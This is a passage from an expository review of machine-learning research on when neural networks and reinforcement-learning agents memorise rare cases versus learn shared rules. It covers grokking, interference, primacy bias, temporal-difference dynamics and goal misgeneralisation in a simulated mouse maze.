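Natural photos produced the same effect, though less consistently. In these trials, only one kind of object appeared in a certain setting during training, such as airplanes in autumn scenes. A network could then mistake a bear in an autumn scene for an airplane. Ten such training photos, less than 0.02% of the total, significantly increased these mistakes in five of nine trials.

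Accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed, but accuracy on images with the added pattern fell further once there were about 10 to 100 altered training images. This damage would barely raise the average error in Feldman's bound, because the pattern is rare in the training distribution over which that error is averaged, but the harm appears when the pattern becomes common in use.

Weight decay and random noise added to the inputs weakened the false associations without much loss of ordinary accuracy, but neither eliminated them. Weight decay also stopped the networks of Zhou and colleagues from memorising useful characters. A general restraint on memorising can therefore suppress useful associations along with harmful ones, because the learner cannot distinguish which of its single examples are worth keeping.

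### Returning to a rare situation

Feldman's learner has to fit outliers because the frequencies of their subpopulations are unknown. If they were known, it could ignore the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy. A photo classifier is limited to the sample it gets, but an agent can sometimes return to a situation it has met only once. In a simulator, for example, researchers can save the state and restart the agent from it a hundred times.

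Repetition helps the agent find the right action and may reveal a rule that a single visit would not, but it does not show how often the situation arises on its own. To learn that, the agent needs more experience under normal conditions, which will also bring new singletons. In Feldman's Zipfian case, doubling the sample to 100,000 would reduce the share of singletons from 17% to about 12%, but their number would rise from about 8,500 to about 11,700.

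An agent cannot always return to a rare situation. Nobody can safely repeat a serious road accident to give a driving agent more practice, and an agent whose policy has changed may no longer reach a situation it met early in training. One visit also gives an agent less information than one labelled photo gives a classifier, because the label is the correct answer, whereas the reward only shows how well the chosen action turned out. The agent may therefore need several visits before it has an answer worth storing.

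### Average error as the aim

A low average error is the wrong aim when mistakes in rare situations are especially harmful. If each failure with the 30 rarest objects in the lifting task did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary failure, failing with all of them would do as much harm as failing in about 80% of ordinary cases. Weighting errors by the harm they do can therefore give a learner a strong reason to learn rare cases that barely affect the average error.

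Limiting memorisation can also raise error more in some groups than in others, which an average doesn't show. Feldman considers two groups of cases with equally varied subpopulations, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. Capping every memorisation score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one.

A learner should not necessarily memorise more when rare errors are serious. Bayat and colleagues compared average accuracy with accuracy on the worst-performing group in several data sets. On Waterbirds, a collection in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land, standard training reached 97.3% on average but 72.6% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the figures were 95.6% and 47.2%.

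They then used predictions from networks that had not trained on an example to judge whether a model would get it wrong without memorising it, and gave such examples more weight in training. On Waterbirds, this lowered average accuracy to 90.4% but raised worst-group accuracy to 88.1%. On CelebA, average accuracy fell to 92.4% and worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%. Estimated memorisation on Waterbirds also fell, so the network did better on rare combinations of bird and background while depending less on the particular training photos of them.

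## Why varied, frequent experience produces shared rules

Feldman's argument explains why a learner would benefit from storing answers for rare cases, but not why a network would learn rules for common ones. Large networks have the capacity to store every answer, which would also produce a perfect training score. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes how image classifiers fitted entirely random labels on ImageNet. Networks of the same kind generalise well when the labels are real, so something in training must favour shared rules where they exist.

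### A race between pathways

Varied, frequent experience produces shared rules partly because of how quickly networks learn them. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks with several input and output channels. Each task is to take an item from one input channel, transform it and send the result to one output channel. Ten input and ten output channels give 100 tasks, all requiring the same transformation. The network can send every task through one shared middle layer or build a separate pathway for each, and either solution would reduce the training error to zero.

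The two solutions grow at different speeds. If M² is the number of tasks and P is the number that use a given pathway, the strength of that pathway's middle layer, B₂, grows in proportion to

(P/M²) × B₁² × (remaining error)

where B₁ is the strength of the layers on either side. With 100 tasks, P/M² is 1 for a fully shared pathway and 1/100 for a pathway that serves one task. B₁ also grows faster in the shared pathway, and because growth in one layer speeds up growth in the other, a small early lead widens. Once the shared pathway gives the right answers, the remaining error is close to zero, which leaves the separate pathways almost nothing to learn from.

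A shared pathway also works for combinations of channels that the network was never trained on. Saxe and colleagues found that the shared pathway reliably came to dominate when training covered about 40% of the combinations. They found a similar threshold with real images, using up to 10,000 tasks made by rotating the pictures and reordering the labels. Below this threshold, the networks did well on the combinations they were trained on but worse on the rest.

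Networks that started with large random weights also learned the combinations they were trained on but failed on the others. Their random starting features could already fit the training tasks, so they never developed shared features. The experimenters also specified which channels were open for each task, so the network did not have to learn what the tasks had in common.

The factor P/M² is the share of training cases that pass through the pathway. If a single task made up 83% of training, a pathway for that task alone would have a factor of 0.83. The race therefore explains why a network learns one rule for many cases faster than a separate answer for each, but it gives a rule little advantage over a stored answer to one very frequent case.

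### The cost of each stored answer

A network can also switch to a rule after it has fitted its training data. In grokking, a network with perfect training accuracy does badly on new examples for a long time, then improves until it gets nearly all of them right. A standard task is to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

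Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the switch to a difference in the size of the weights needed to store the sums and to compute them. Once a network gets its training examples right, it can reduce its error further only by giving the right answers more confidently, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so if the network contains a mechanism for storing and another for computing, training gradually strengthens whichever produces a given level of confidence with smaller weights.

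The cost of a correct rule stays the same as the training set grows, because the rule already gives the right answer for each new example. A mechanism that stores answers has to change for nearly every addition. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two cost the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs 300 units and each stored answer costs 2:

| Different examples | Cost of storing them | Cost of the rule | Cheaper solution |
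|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 300 | Storing |
| 150 | 300 | 300 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 300 | Rule |

The example shows how one network could treat common and rare situations differently, although the resources a real network needs to store answers need not rise linearly with their number. An agent that has met 1,000 different unlocked doors would do better with a rule for them. If it has met only 20 locked doors, and these need a rule of their own, storing 20 answers takes fewer resources. Meeting one of those 20 doors another thousand times would not change this, because the agent would still need only one answer for it.

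Varma and colleagues tested memorising and using the rule separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorise, and others on so many sums that nearly all of their output came from the rule. As predicted, the memorising networks needed larger weights for larger datasets, while the size of the dataset made no difference to the weights the other networks needed.

The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the rule from the full dataset and trained them further on a small part of it. Accuracy on the remaining sums fell to near zero, even though the networks had received no new or contradictory examples. The drop was abrupt below a certain dataset size, which did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. An agent whose policy settles into a few familiar routes might lose a rule in a similar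 way, although these experiments did not involve agents.

When the training set is near the critical size, a network can end up with a mixture of memorisation and a general rule. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83%. Mixtures are probably more common in more complex tasks. Varma and colleagues note that realistic problems involve many mechanisms that differ in efficiency and speed, and that grokking can occur without weight decay, though more slowly. They suspect that gradient descent also favours more efficient solutions.

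### How long rules and copies take

In grokking, a network memorises the answers first and learns the rule later, whereas in the race between pathways it learns the shared solution faster. Varma and colleagues leave open why the rule takes longer in their task. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, found that the order depends on how complicated the rule is and how many examples there are.

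Wang and colleagues trained networks to generate black-and-white images of 36 pixels, divided into groups of equal size. In every training image, each group contained an even number of pixels of one colour. They recorded when more than 90% of the generated images obeyed this rule, and when more than 10% were copies of training images.

With groups of two pixels the network learned the rule in about 1,000 training steps. With groups of three it took about 10,000, and with groups of four about 100,000. The networks did not learn the rule within a million steps for groups of nine or more. The complexity of the rule hardly affected when copying began, which depended mainly on the number of training images, N:

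steps until copying ≈ 35 × N^1.14

This gives about 95,000 steps for 1,024 images and 460,000 for 4,096. The extra time can determine whether a network learns the rule. With groups of six, networks trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images began copying before they had learned the rule, while some trained on 4,096 or more did learn it. Larger networks learned rules sooner but also began copying sooner, so they did not necessarily have more time between the two.

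The network began copying images after it had trained on each one roughly 10,000 times. A label or an action may take far fewer repetitions to store than a whole image, but storing it also takes training, so an agent that meets a situation only a few times may never store an answer for it.

An image that obeys the rule can be new as a whole but made of familiar parts. There are only four valid groups of three pixels, and each appears thousands of times in the training set. Wang and colleagues found that most of the valid groups in the generated images had appeared in training. The networks made new images mainly by combining stored groups.

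### Which tasks fit into a network

A network with limited capacity may have room for neither a rule nor a stored answer, as in the narrow networks of Huang and colleagues. They define a feature's utility as its strength multiplied by the task's frequency. A network with room for N features does best on average if it learns the N with the highest utility.

The frequencies of the 32 tasks followed a power law, with the frequency of the kth most common task proportional to 1/k^β. Within each task, the strength of the jth feature was proportional to 1/j². When β is 1, a feature's utility is therefore proportional to 1/(k × j²). On this scale, the strongest feature of the rarest task has a utility of 1/32, while even the fifth feature of the most common task has 1/25. Because 43 features of other tasks rank above the rarest task's first feature, a network with room for 40 features should learn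 nothing about that task, while one with room for 50 should learn something about every task. Huang and colleagues trained networks of many widths, and the networks' errors closely followed this ranking.

Width also affected whether a network retained what it had learned. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for a fixed period, for example 1,280 steps, then supplied all the missed examples at once, so that the task's overall share stayed the same. Narrow networks improved at the task after each batch but lost the improvement before the next one, because updates for common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks kept enough of the improvement to build on, because they had learned the common tasks so thoroughly that those tasks produced only weak updates.

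To see whether this holds for language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They inserted two artificial tasks into the ordinary text: comparing two tokens according to a hidden ordering, and modular addition. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than the smaller ones. They also answered correctly for pairs absent from training, so they had learned more than the individual examples. On modular addition, only the larger models generalised, and only when the task was relatively frequent.

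The spacing of the examples mattered here too, as supplying 100 every 100 batches led to a higher error than supplying one in every batch. In the 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction needed for the comparison task, whereas in the 1-billion-parameter model the two were almost unrelated.

A larger model can therefore learn some rare tasks that a smaller one could not, if the smaller one had enough examples but too little capacity. Some even rarer tasks remain out of reach, and Huang and colleagues did not test extremely low frequencies. Extra capacity also cannot replace missing information. If an agent has met only one icy bridge, a larger network may remember it better, but that visit may not show which other bridges need the same response. Huang and colleagues add that making a task more frequent in training may be more efficient than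 enlarging the model.

### Frequent verbs that follow no rule

All of these mechanisms favour a solution that works for a large share of training. That share can come from many different situations or from one situation repeated many times. An agent that opens the same door a million times needs only one stored response to do it.

English verbs are an example. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (Lieberman, Michel and colleagues, 2007) notes that fewer than 3% of English verbs are irregular, but the ten most common verbs all are, including "be", "have" and "go". Speakers hear "went" often enough to memorise it, so they don't need a rule that turns "go" into "went", which would apply to no other verb. New verbs such as "google" take the regular ending "-ed".

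Lieberman and colleagues followed 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English, of which 98 are still irregular. A verb that is 100 times less frequent becomes regular about ten times as fast. Of the twelve rarest verbs in the study, only "slink" is still irregular, while the frequent verbs "be" and "have" have stayed irregular throughout. People memorise frequent exceptions and fall back on the common rule for rare ones. This pattern matches the distinctions made earlier, although it comes from generations of speakers rather than a neural network.

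Linguists distinguish between token frequency, the number of times a form occurs, and type frequency, the number of different words that follow a pattern. *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition* reviews evidence that patterns with high type frequency extend more readily to new words, although this effect is hard to separate from the effect of variety in how the words sound. A form with very high token frequency may contribute nothing to a rule. Children hear "said" constantly, but this does not lead them to use "pled" as the past tense of "play".

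Very frequent regular words may weaken a rule if people memorise them whole. In *The evolutionary causes of irregularity*, 46 adults learned 48 invented words with regular or irregular endings. The results support the idea that a regular rule generalises more easily when the most frequent words are the exceptions.

*Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It* describes a proposed Tolerance Principle, under which a rule that could apply to N words remains productive with up to N/ln N exceptions. That allows 21 exceptions among 100 words and 144 among 1,000, with each word counted once however often speakers use it. The principle did not quite fit the study's experimental results, possibly because it ignores repetition.

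A network can treat a pattern that linguists call irregular as a rule if enough verbs follow it. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn*, Kakolu Ramarao and Tang (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Spanish verbs. Verbs sharing an irregular stem change made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the training set. The larger their share, the more the networks preferred the irregular pattern for invented verbs, while people consistently favoured the regular one. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that when the irregular pattern made up 90% of training, accuracy was 88–90% on that pattern but only 24–29% on the regular one, which was now rare.

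### Storing common cases and generalising from rare ones

A skewed distribution can even reverse the roles the account gives to common and rare situations. A study of how transformers use examples, by the researchers who built the lifting task and several colleagues, showed this. A transformer can answer from information stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning) or from examples in its current input (in-context learning). For an agent, the equivalent of in-context learning would be using what it observed earlier in the same episode.

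In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence had eight characters with their labels, followed by a character for the network to label. Each character had an arbitrary label that stayed the same throughout training. In most sequences, the final character appeared three times among the eight, so the network could either remember its label or copy it from the context.

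In the test of in-context learning, the network received two characters that were absent from training, labelled 0 and 1, and had to label another drawing of one of them. In the test of in-weights learning, it had to label a familiar character that did not appear in the context.

Increasing the number of equally common characters from 100 to 1,600 made the networks rely less on their weights and more on the context. Fewer repetitions of each character did not fully explain this, because the networks trained on 1,600 had stored fewer labels even after the same number of repetitions per character. More varied drawings of each character also strengthened in-context learning, although they made the characters harder to recognise.

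Chan and colleagues then gave 12,800 characters a Zipfian distribution. At an exponent of 1, the networks stored the labels of the ten most common characters and could also label new characters from context. They never stored the labels of rare characters. Without help from the context, they labelled these no better than chance at any exponent. The networks appear to have learned a general procedure from the long tail of different characters.

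Skew helps only under certain conditions. At an exponent of 3, the three most common characters made up 97% of the data, and the networks lost their in-context ability. Recurrent networks, an older type that processes a sequence step by step, never acquired that ability from the same data. The sequences also had to be "bursty", with the same characters recurring within a sequence. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates this property into how often a pair of items recurs in the context and how reliably the second item follows the first.

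The general procedure can also disappear with further training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reports that networks often lost in-context learning as they stored more in their weights. Moderate skew delayed this, but with a skew exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of tasks and the length of training separately. In one of its three settings, a network sees a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. It can memorise the proportions in every training urn and work out which urn it is facing, or it can count the balls of each colour so far, which also works for new urns. Networks trained on few urns memorised them, and networks trained on many learned to count. With an intermediate number, they first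 counted and later switched to memorising. The training time before this switch grew faster than the number of urns.

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from stored answers to a rule. The difference may come from how well each solution fits the training data. In modular addition both can fit it perfectly, so training comes to favour the more efficient one. In the urn task, knowing the exact training urns gives better predictions than counting. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this switch as a trade-off in which the network starts with the simpler solution and adopts the more complex one once enough training supports it. Long training on the same situations can therefore either establish a rule or replace it with stored answers.

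### Rules that fail only in rare cases

Even when a network learns a shared rule, it may be the wrong one. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence about whether they learned addition or quus, however many sums they have practised.

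*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) proves a version of this for learners whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as position in a sequence. For any such learner, there is another that behaves identically on all the training inputs but differently on some longer one. The paper's transformer, trained to reverse sequences, made no errors at 40 symbols but was at chance by 50. By contrast, longer sequences create no new kinds of situation for a procedure that only checks whether two things match. For reversal, inputs of two symbols already cover all eight situations that can arise in the paper's procedure.

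Varied training helps a network generalise only along the dimensions that vary. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) re-examined a network trained on many small artificial languages, whose words stand for coloured discs or for instructions such as "repeat three times". No instruction in training produced more than eight discs. The network struggled with rules even slightly outside those it had trained on and was inconsistent on some problems of a familiar type.

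Common situations can favour a wrong rule over the right one. For example, an agent that learns to choose moves by location may go to the door without its key. Nearly every training case reinforces such a rule, and if it is simpler than the correct rule, it also takes up less capacity.

Using the invented figures above, suppose a simple rule takes 100 units to store and is wrong in 20 known exceptions. Storing those exceptions at 2 units each brings the total to 140, still less than the 300 units for the correct rule. The correct rule takes less storage only when there are more than 100 different exceptions. If the network stores none of the exceptions, it uses the common behaviour in those situations too. More practice in common situations would not reveal the mistake, because both rules give the same answer there. The agent needs situations where the rules give different answers, and these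 may be the rare ones.

### The claim about common situations, corrected

A network tends to learn a shared rule when many different situations call for the same response, the rule is simple enough to find during training, and the network has room for it. This is more accurate than the account's first claim, that an agent learns general rules from the few situations that make up most of its experience. Frequency helps by supplying training steps and by giving common tasks priority when capacity is limited. But a network may just store a situation that comes up constantly, and it can learn a general skill from many situations that are each rare. A rule learned in this way is reliable only where training distinguished it from simpler rules that also fit. The evidence comes mostly from networks trained on fixed tasks with correct answers, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to find good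 actions from reward, and its own behaviour affects how varied its experience is.

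## What reinforcement learning adds to the imbalance

An agent's expected return is an average over the situations it meets. If situation number c comes up with frequency q_c and the agent earns an average return of J_c there, the expected return is

J = q₁J₁ + q₂J₂ + q₃J₃ + …

Each gradient step on J is therefore a sum of the steps for each situation, weighted by how often that situation occurs. A situation that occurs in one episode in a thousand contributes a thousandth of what it would if it occurred in every episode.

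### Frequency and learning speed

Suppose an agent has two actions in some situation, and the right one earns 1 while the wrong one earns 0. Its success rate s depends on a single weight u through the logistic function s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which has a slope of s(1 − s). The expected step in u per episode is then

Δu = η × q × s(1 − s)

where η sets the size of the step and q is the frequency of the situation. If every situation has its own weight, learning at q = 0.001 takes a thousand times as many episodes as learning at q = 1. With η = 0.1, raising the success rate from 50% to 90% takes about 130 episodes in a situation that comes up every time and about 130,000 in the rare one. Both figures amount to about 130 visits. With separate weights, the rare situation suffers only from scarcity, and the agent would master it if training lasted long enough.

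The factor s(1 − s) slows learning further. An agent that starts with a success rate of 1% needs about 1,200 visits to reach 90%, because it learns only from the few attempts that earn a reward. At q = 0.001, only one episode in 100,000 would at first earn a reward in this situation. For a learner that receives the correct answer, the factor is 1 − s, which is largest when the learner is usually wrong.

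The learning step also scales with the size of the reward. On average, a reward of 1,000 would make up for a situation's frequency of 0.001, but the agent would learn in rare, very large jumps, which could disrupt what it has learned elsewhere.

### Help and harm through shared weights

With shared weights, a step for one situation also affects others. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure this interference by the inner product of two gradients:

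ρ = ∇J_A · ∇J_B

This multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. It is positive if situations A and B call for similar changes to the weights and negative if they call for opposite ones. To a first approximation, a step of size η for B changes the return in A by ηρ. If training consists only of A and B, the expected change in A per episode is

η × (q_A‖∇J_A‖² + q_Bρ)

where ‖∇J_A‖ is the length of A's gradient.

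Suppose A makes up 0.1% of episodes, both gradients have length 1, and ρ is 0.1. Practice in A contributes 0.001 to the sum in brackets, while practice in B contributes about 0.1, so the agent learns A about 100 times as fast as it would from practice in A alone. If ρ is −0.1 instead, the agent gets worse at A almost as quickly. A slight overlap with a common situation can therefore affect learning in a rare one far more than practice in the rare one does, at least until the agent has mastered the common situation and that situation's gradient has shrunk.

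Negative interference can hold back learning even when situations are equally common. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed an agent with two situations and two actions, where a different action is right in each situation. The agent has separate weights for each situation, plus a shared weight that makes one action more likely everywhere and the other less likely. If J₁ and J₂ are its success rates, the first changes at the rate

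2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is the effect of practice in situation 1, and the second is the damage from practice in situation 2. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time in situation 1 and 50% in situation 2. The formula gives −0.006 for situation 1, and the matching formula for situation 2 gives +0.103, so the agent gets worse in situation 1, where it is already weaker, while it improves in situation 2. If situation 2 is also nine times as common as situation 1, with the total number of episodes unchanged, the success rate in situation 1 falls about six times as fast.

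The damage fades once the agent has mastered situation 2, but by then it may earn rewards in situation 1 so rarely that its overall performance stays flat for a long time. Schaul and colleagues call this ray interference, after a plot that they thought looked like a ray, the fish. If the agent starts out bad at both situations, one is more likely than not to suppress the other at first.

With eight situations, agents typically learned roughly three at first and then the rest one at a time, with each plateau exponentially longer than the last. The effect disappeared when each situation had its own network or when a random policy supplied the training data. Schaul and colleagues expect the effect to be worse when agents visit some situations more often than others, though they note that many deep reinforcement-learning agents show no plateaus. In those agents, helpful interference may outweigh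 harmful interference.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, found a similar effect in a language model trained on mathematics problems with a policy-gradient method. They classed a problem as hard if the model had failed all 128 attempts at it. Under this method, if every attempt at a problem fails, the update for that problem is zero. Adding 256 easier problems to 256 hard ones sped up progress on the hard set at first, but progress then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. A difference in frequency cannot explain this, because the two sets were the same size.

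They also trained the model on one hard problem together with one easy one. An unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard problem much more than a related one did, although the model started with similar success rates on both. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise reports that learning some problems can hinder others, and that learning concentrates on problems the model can already solve.

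### Situations that the agent makes rare

In reinforcement learning, an agent's own choices determine how often it encounters many situations. For example, an agent might be in a room with two doors. The left door always leads to a reward of 0.5. Behind the right door are ten levers, one of which gives a reward of 1. At first the agent picks the correct lever 10% of the time, so the right door is worth only 0.1 on average, and training makes the agent choose the left door.

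If p is the probability that the agent chooses the right door, its learning speed at the levers is proportional to p × s(1 − s). When p falls from 50% to 1%, it learns there fifty times more slowly. The right door would become the better choice once the agent could find the correct lever more than half the time, but it stops practising long before then because its own choices, rather than anything in the environment, make the levers rare.

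Penalties can have the same effect. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) argues that penalties for dangerous mistakes early in training discourage exploration, which leaves the agent with less varied data. Avoiding danger is usually right, but an agent that has learned to keep off ice gets little practice driving on it and may drive badly if it ends up there anyway.

### The weight of early experience

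An agent may also fail to learn from useful experience it has collected. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. One cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experience from which many agents repeatedly draw training data. Suppose an agent stores one experience per step and, after each step, trains on one drawn at random from the buffer. Over a million steps, it will use the experience from step 100 about nine times on average, and the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times.

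To test an extreme case, Nikishin and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and trained it on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. In another experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. A fresh agent that started with the failed agent's stored experience learned quickly, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the first agent's network.

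One agent had to swing up a pole and was rewarded only for success. It made no progress, although about 2% of its stored attempts had reached the goal. It had neither learned a general rule nor memorised a solution. When Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset the last layers of such agents' networks but kept the stored experience, the agents learned the task almost perfectly.

Resets raised typical scores on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance. They helped most when agents trained many times on each piece of experience. In some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run, resets made no lasting difference, so the bias does not affect every agent.

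The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that explanations of the bias now place less emphasis on early overfitting and more on measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding and weights that grow too large. *Fisher-Guided Selective Forgetting* (2025) tracked how sensitive two simulated robots' networks were to changes in their weights. Sensitivity rose sharply early in training and then fell while performance was still improving, which suggests that later experience had less effect on what the networks had learned.

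Early training on skewed data can slow the learning of rare cases, even when later training concentrates on them. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first trained networks to label handwritten digits whose frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, then continued with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for each correct label. Their main comparison used an exponent of 1.2, at which the most common of the ten digits makes up about 41% of the data and the rarest 2.6%.

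The more skewed the initial training, the longer the networks took to master the rare digits during reinforcement learning, and the fewer weights changed. Long practice on mostly rare digits also made the networks worse at the common ones, so interference can harm common cases too if training mostly leaves them out for long enough.

Using a larger model may reduce the problem. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that the harm from unhelpful early data fell sharply as models grew, until the order of the data made almost no difference to final performance. Those models were not trained with reinforcement learning, however, so their early mistakes could not affect which data they received later.

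### Why temporal-difference learning leans towards memorising

The targets in temporal-difference learning depend on the agent's own estimates, so they are unreliable early in training and can make neighbouring states interfere with each other. For two states x and y, the interference is

ρ = δₓδᵧ × (∇V(x) · ∇V(y))

where δ is the difference between a state's estimate and its target. Similar states usually have similar gradients, so the inner product is positive. But if one estimate is too high and the other too low, ρ is negative, and correcting one makes the other worse.

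Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with two sequences of estimates in a task without rewards or discounting. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each estimate is 1 below the next, so every update raises an estimate. In 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that changes all the estimates equally improves only half of them. A network can avoid this conflict by treating the states separately, but then it generalises less between them.

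To see whether this happens in practice, Bengio and colleagues trained agents to uncover an image piece by piece and name what it showed. With enough training images, temporal-difference agents with less interference between states tended to have a larger generalisation gap, the opposite of the pattern in ordinary image classifiers. The correlation was mostly weak for policy-gradient agents. Temporal-difference agents also showed no clear trend when the researchers pooled the runs across all training-set sizes.

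Bengio and colleagues then measured how an update for one moment in an Atari game affected prediction errors just before and after it. When networks trained on fixed targets, an update also reduced errors up to about ten steps away. With temporal-difference learning, the benefit to neighbouring moments was less than a tenth as large, and slightly negative under some optimisation methods. Relying less on the agent's own estimates made the gradients at neighbouring moments more alike, which supports the idea that the moving targets are partly responsible, though the researchers do not fully explain the mechanism.

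Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, derive one possible mechanism from the order in which temporal-difference learning corrects errors. For a fixed policy, the errors in a table of value estimates can be treated as a sum of patterns over the states. Replacing the error in each state with the average error in the states that follow it only scales certain patterns, called eigenvectors, by a number λ, the eigenvalue. λ is 1 if the error is the same in every state, and negative if the error tends to change sign from one state to the next.

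An update moves each estimate towards a target whose own error is γλ times as large, so the agent sees only a fraction 1 − γλ of the true error. After training time t, the error has therefore shrunk to

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

of its original size. With γ = 0.99, the rate is 0.01 for λ = 1 and 1.495 for λ = −0.5, so the agent corrects the second pattern about 150 times as fast. If every estimate is too low by 10, for instance, every target is too low by 9.9, and the agent sees an error of only 0.1. If the agent learned from complete returns instead of its own estimates, it would correct all patterns at the same rate.

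Temporal-difference learning thus picks up abrupt differences between neighbouring states long before it learns the broad structure of the values. Lyle and colleagues argue that fitting such uneven targets early on trains a network to treat states separately. They tested this by updating a network on one state at a time and recording how its estimates for the other states changed. Updating a lookup table this way would change none of the other estimates, while a network with a single weight would change its estimates for all states in the same pattern whichever state it trained on.

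On Atari games with frequent rewards, agents that learned values by temporal differences came to update much like a lookup table, with each update having little effect on other states. When the agents were trained without any rewards, and so had no abrupt differences in value to fit, updates continued to affect many states together. On Procgen games, networks trained only to predict values also updated states more separately than networks that chose actions by policy gradient, at least early in training, though in some cases this difference later disappeared or reversed. Training a fresh network to imitate the finished agent often improved generalisation, which suggests that the agent's learning process was partly responsible for its poorer generalisation.

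This tendency applies to all states, not only rare ones, and the formula doesn't include how often the agent visits each state. A value-based agent may therefore store separate answers for common situations too, contrary to the first half of the account. Weak interference can also protect the estimate for a rare situation, because updates for common situations then barely change it.

Value-based agents can still generalise if their training is varied enough. *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent trained on a single observation of a physical system generalised poorly, but switching among a few similar observations let it handle a wider range of conditions, though only where the same physical behaviour applied.

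### From simple policies to complex ones

How often rare situations occur can also determine how long an agent keeps a simple policy that fails in them. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) analyse an idealised learner that weighs each policy's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable return) against its complexity. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is low when many nearby settings of the network's weights work about as well.

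With little data the learner prefers a simpler policy, even if its regret is higher. It switches to the more complex one after about n episodes, where

n / log n = (difference in complexity) / (difference in regret)

If the complex policy does better only in a situation that occurs with frequency q, the difference in regret is q times its advantage there. With a complexity difference of 10 and an advantage of 1, the switch comes after about 650 episodes when q = 0.1, including 65 visits to the situation, and after about 1.4 million episodes when q = 0.0001, including 140 visits. The rarer situation therefore needs about twice as many visits as well as more episodes, although the formula leaves out smaller terms that could change these figures.

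Elliott and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese on a grid of 121 cells. In 40% of episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was in a random cell. Each of the other 120 cells therefore held the cheese in about 0.5% of episodes. The mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. After a long plateau it began to head for the corner, picking up the cheese if it was on the way. After another plateau it went straight to the cheese. Across 25 agents, the average complexity estimates for these stages were about 28, 126 and 329.

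During the first two stages, the mouse behaved as it did in common situations whenever the cheese was somewhere unusual. It later learned to handle the unusual cases because they called for the same rule and together made up about 60% of training. The cheese appeared in every cell at some point during training, so the experiment does not show whether the mouse could find it in a cell where it had never appeared. Some agents skipped the middle stage when later rewards were discounted less. Elliott and colleagues' theory describes an idealised learner, and they leave open how closely gradient descent follows it.

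If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the mouse learns only to go to the corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied a more complex version of this task and found that agents trained on randomly drawn levels earned little reward when the cheese was elsewhere. Methods that selected more levels with the cheese away from the corner for training corrected this in some cases.

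## Experiments with game-playing agents and robots

Varying where the cheese appears changes the rule that the simulated mouse learns. Researchers have studied this effect of variety mostly by changing how many game levels an agent trains on and then testing it on new ones.

### How many levels an agent needs

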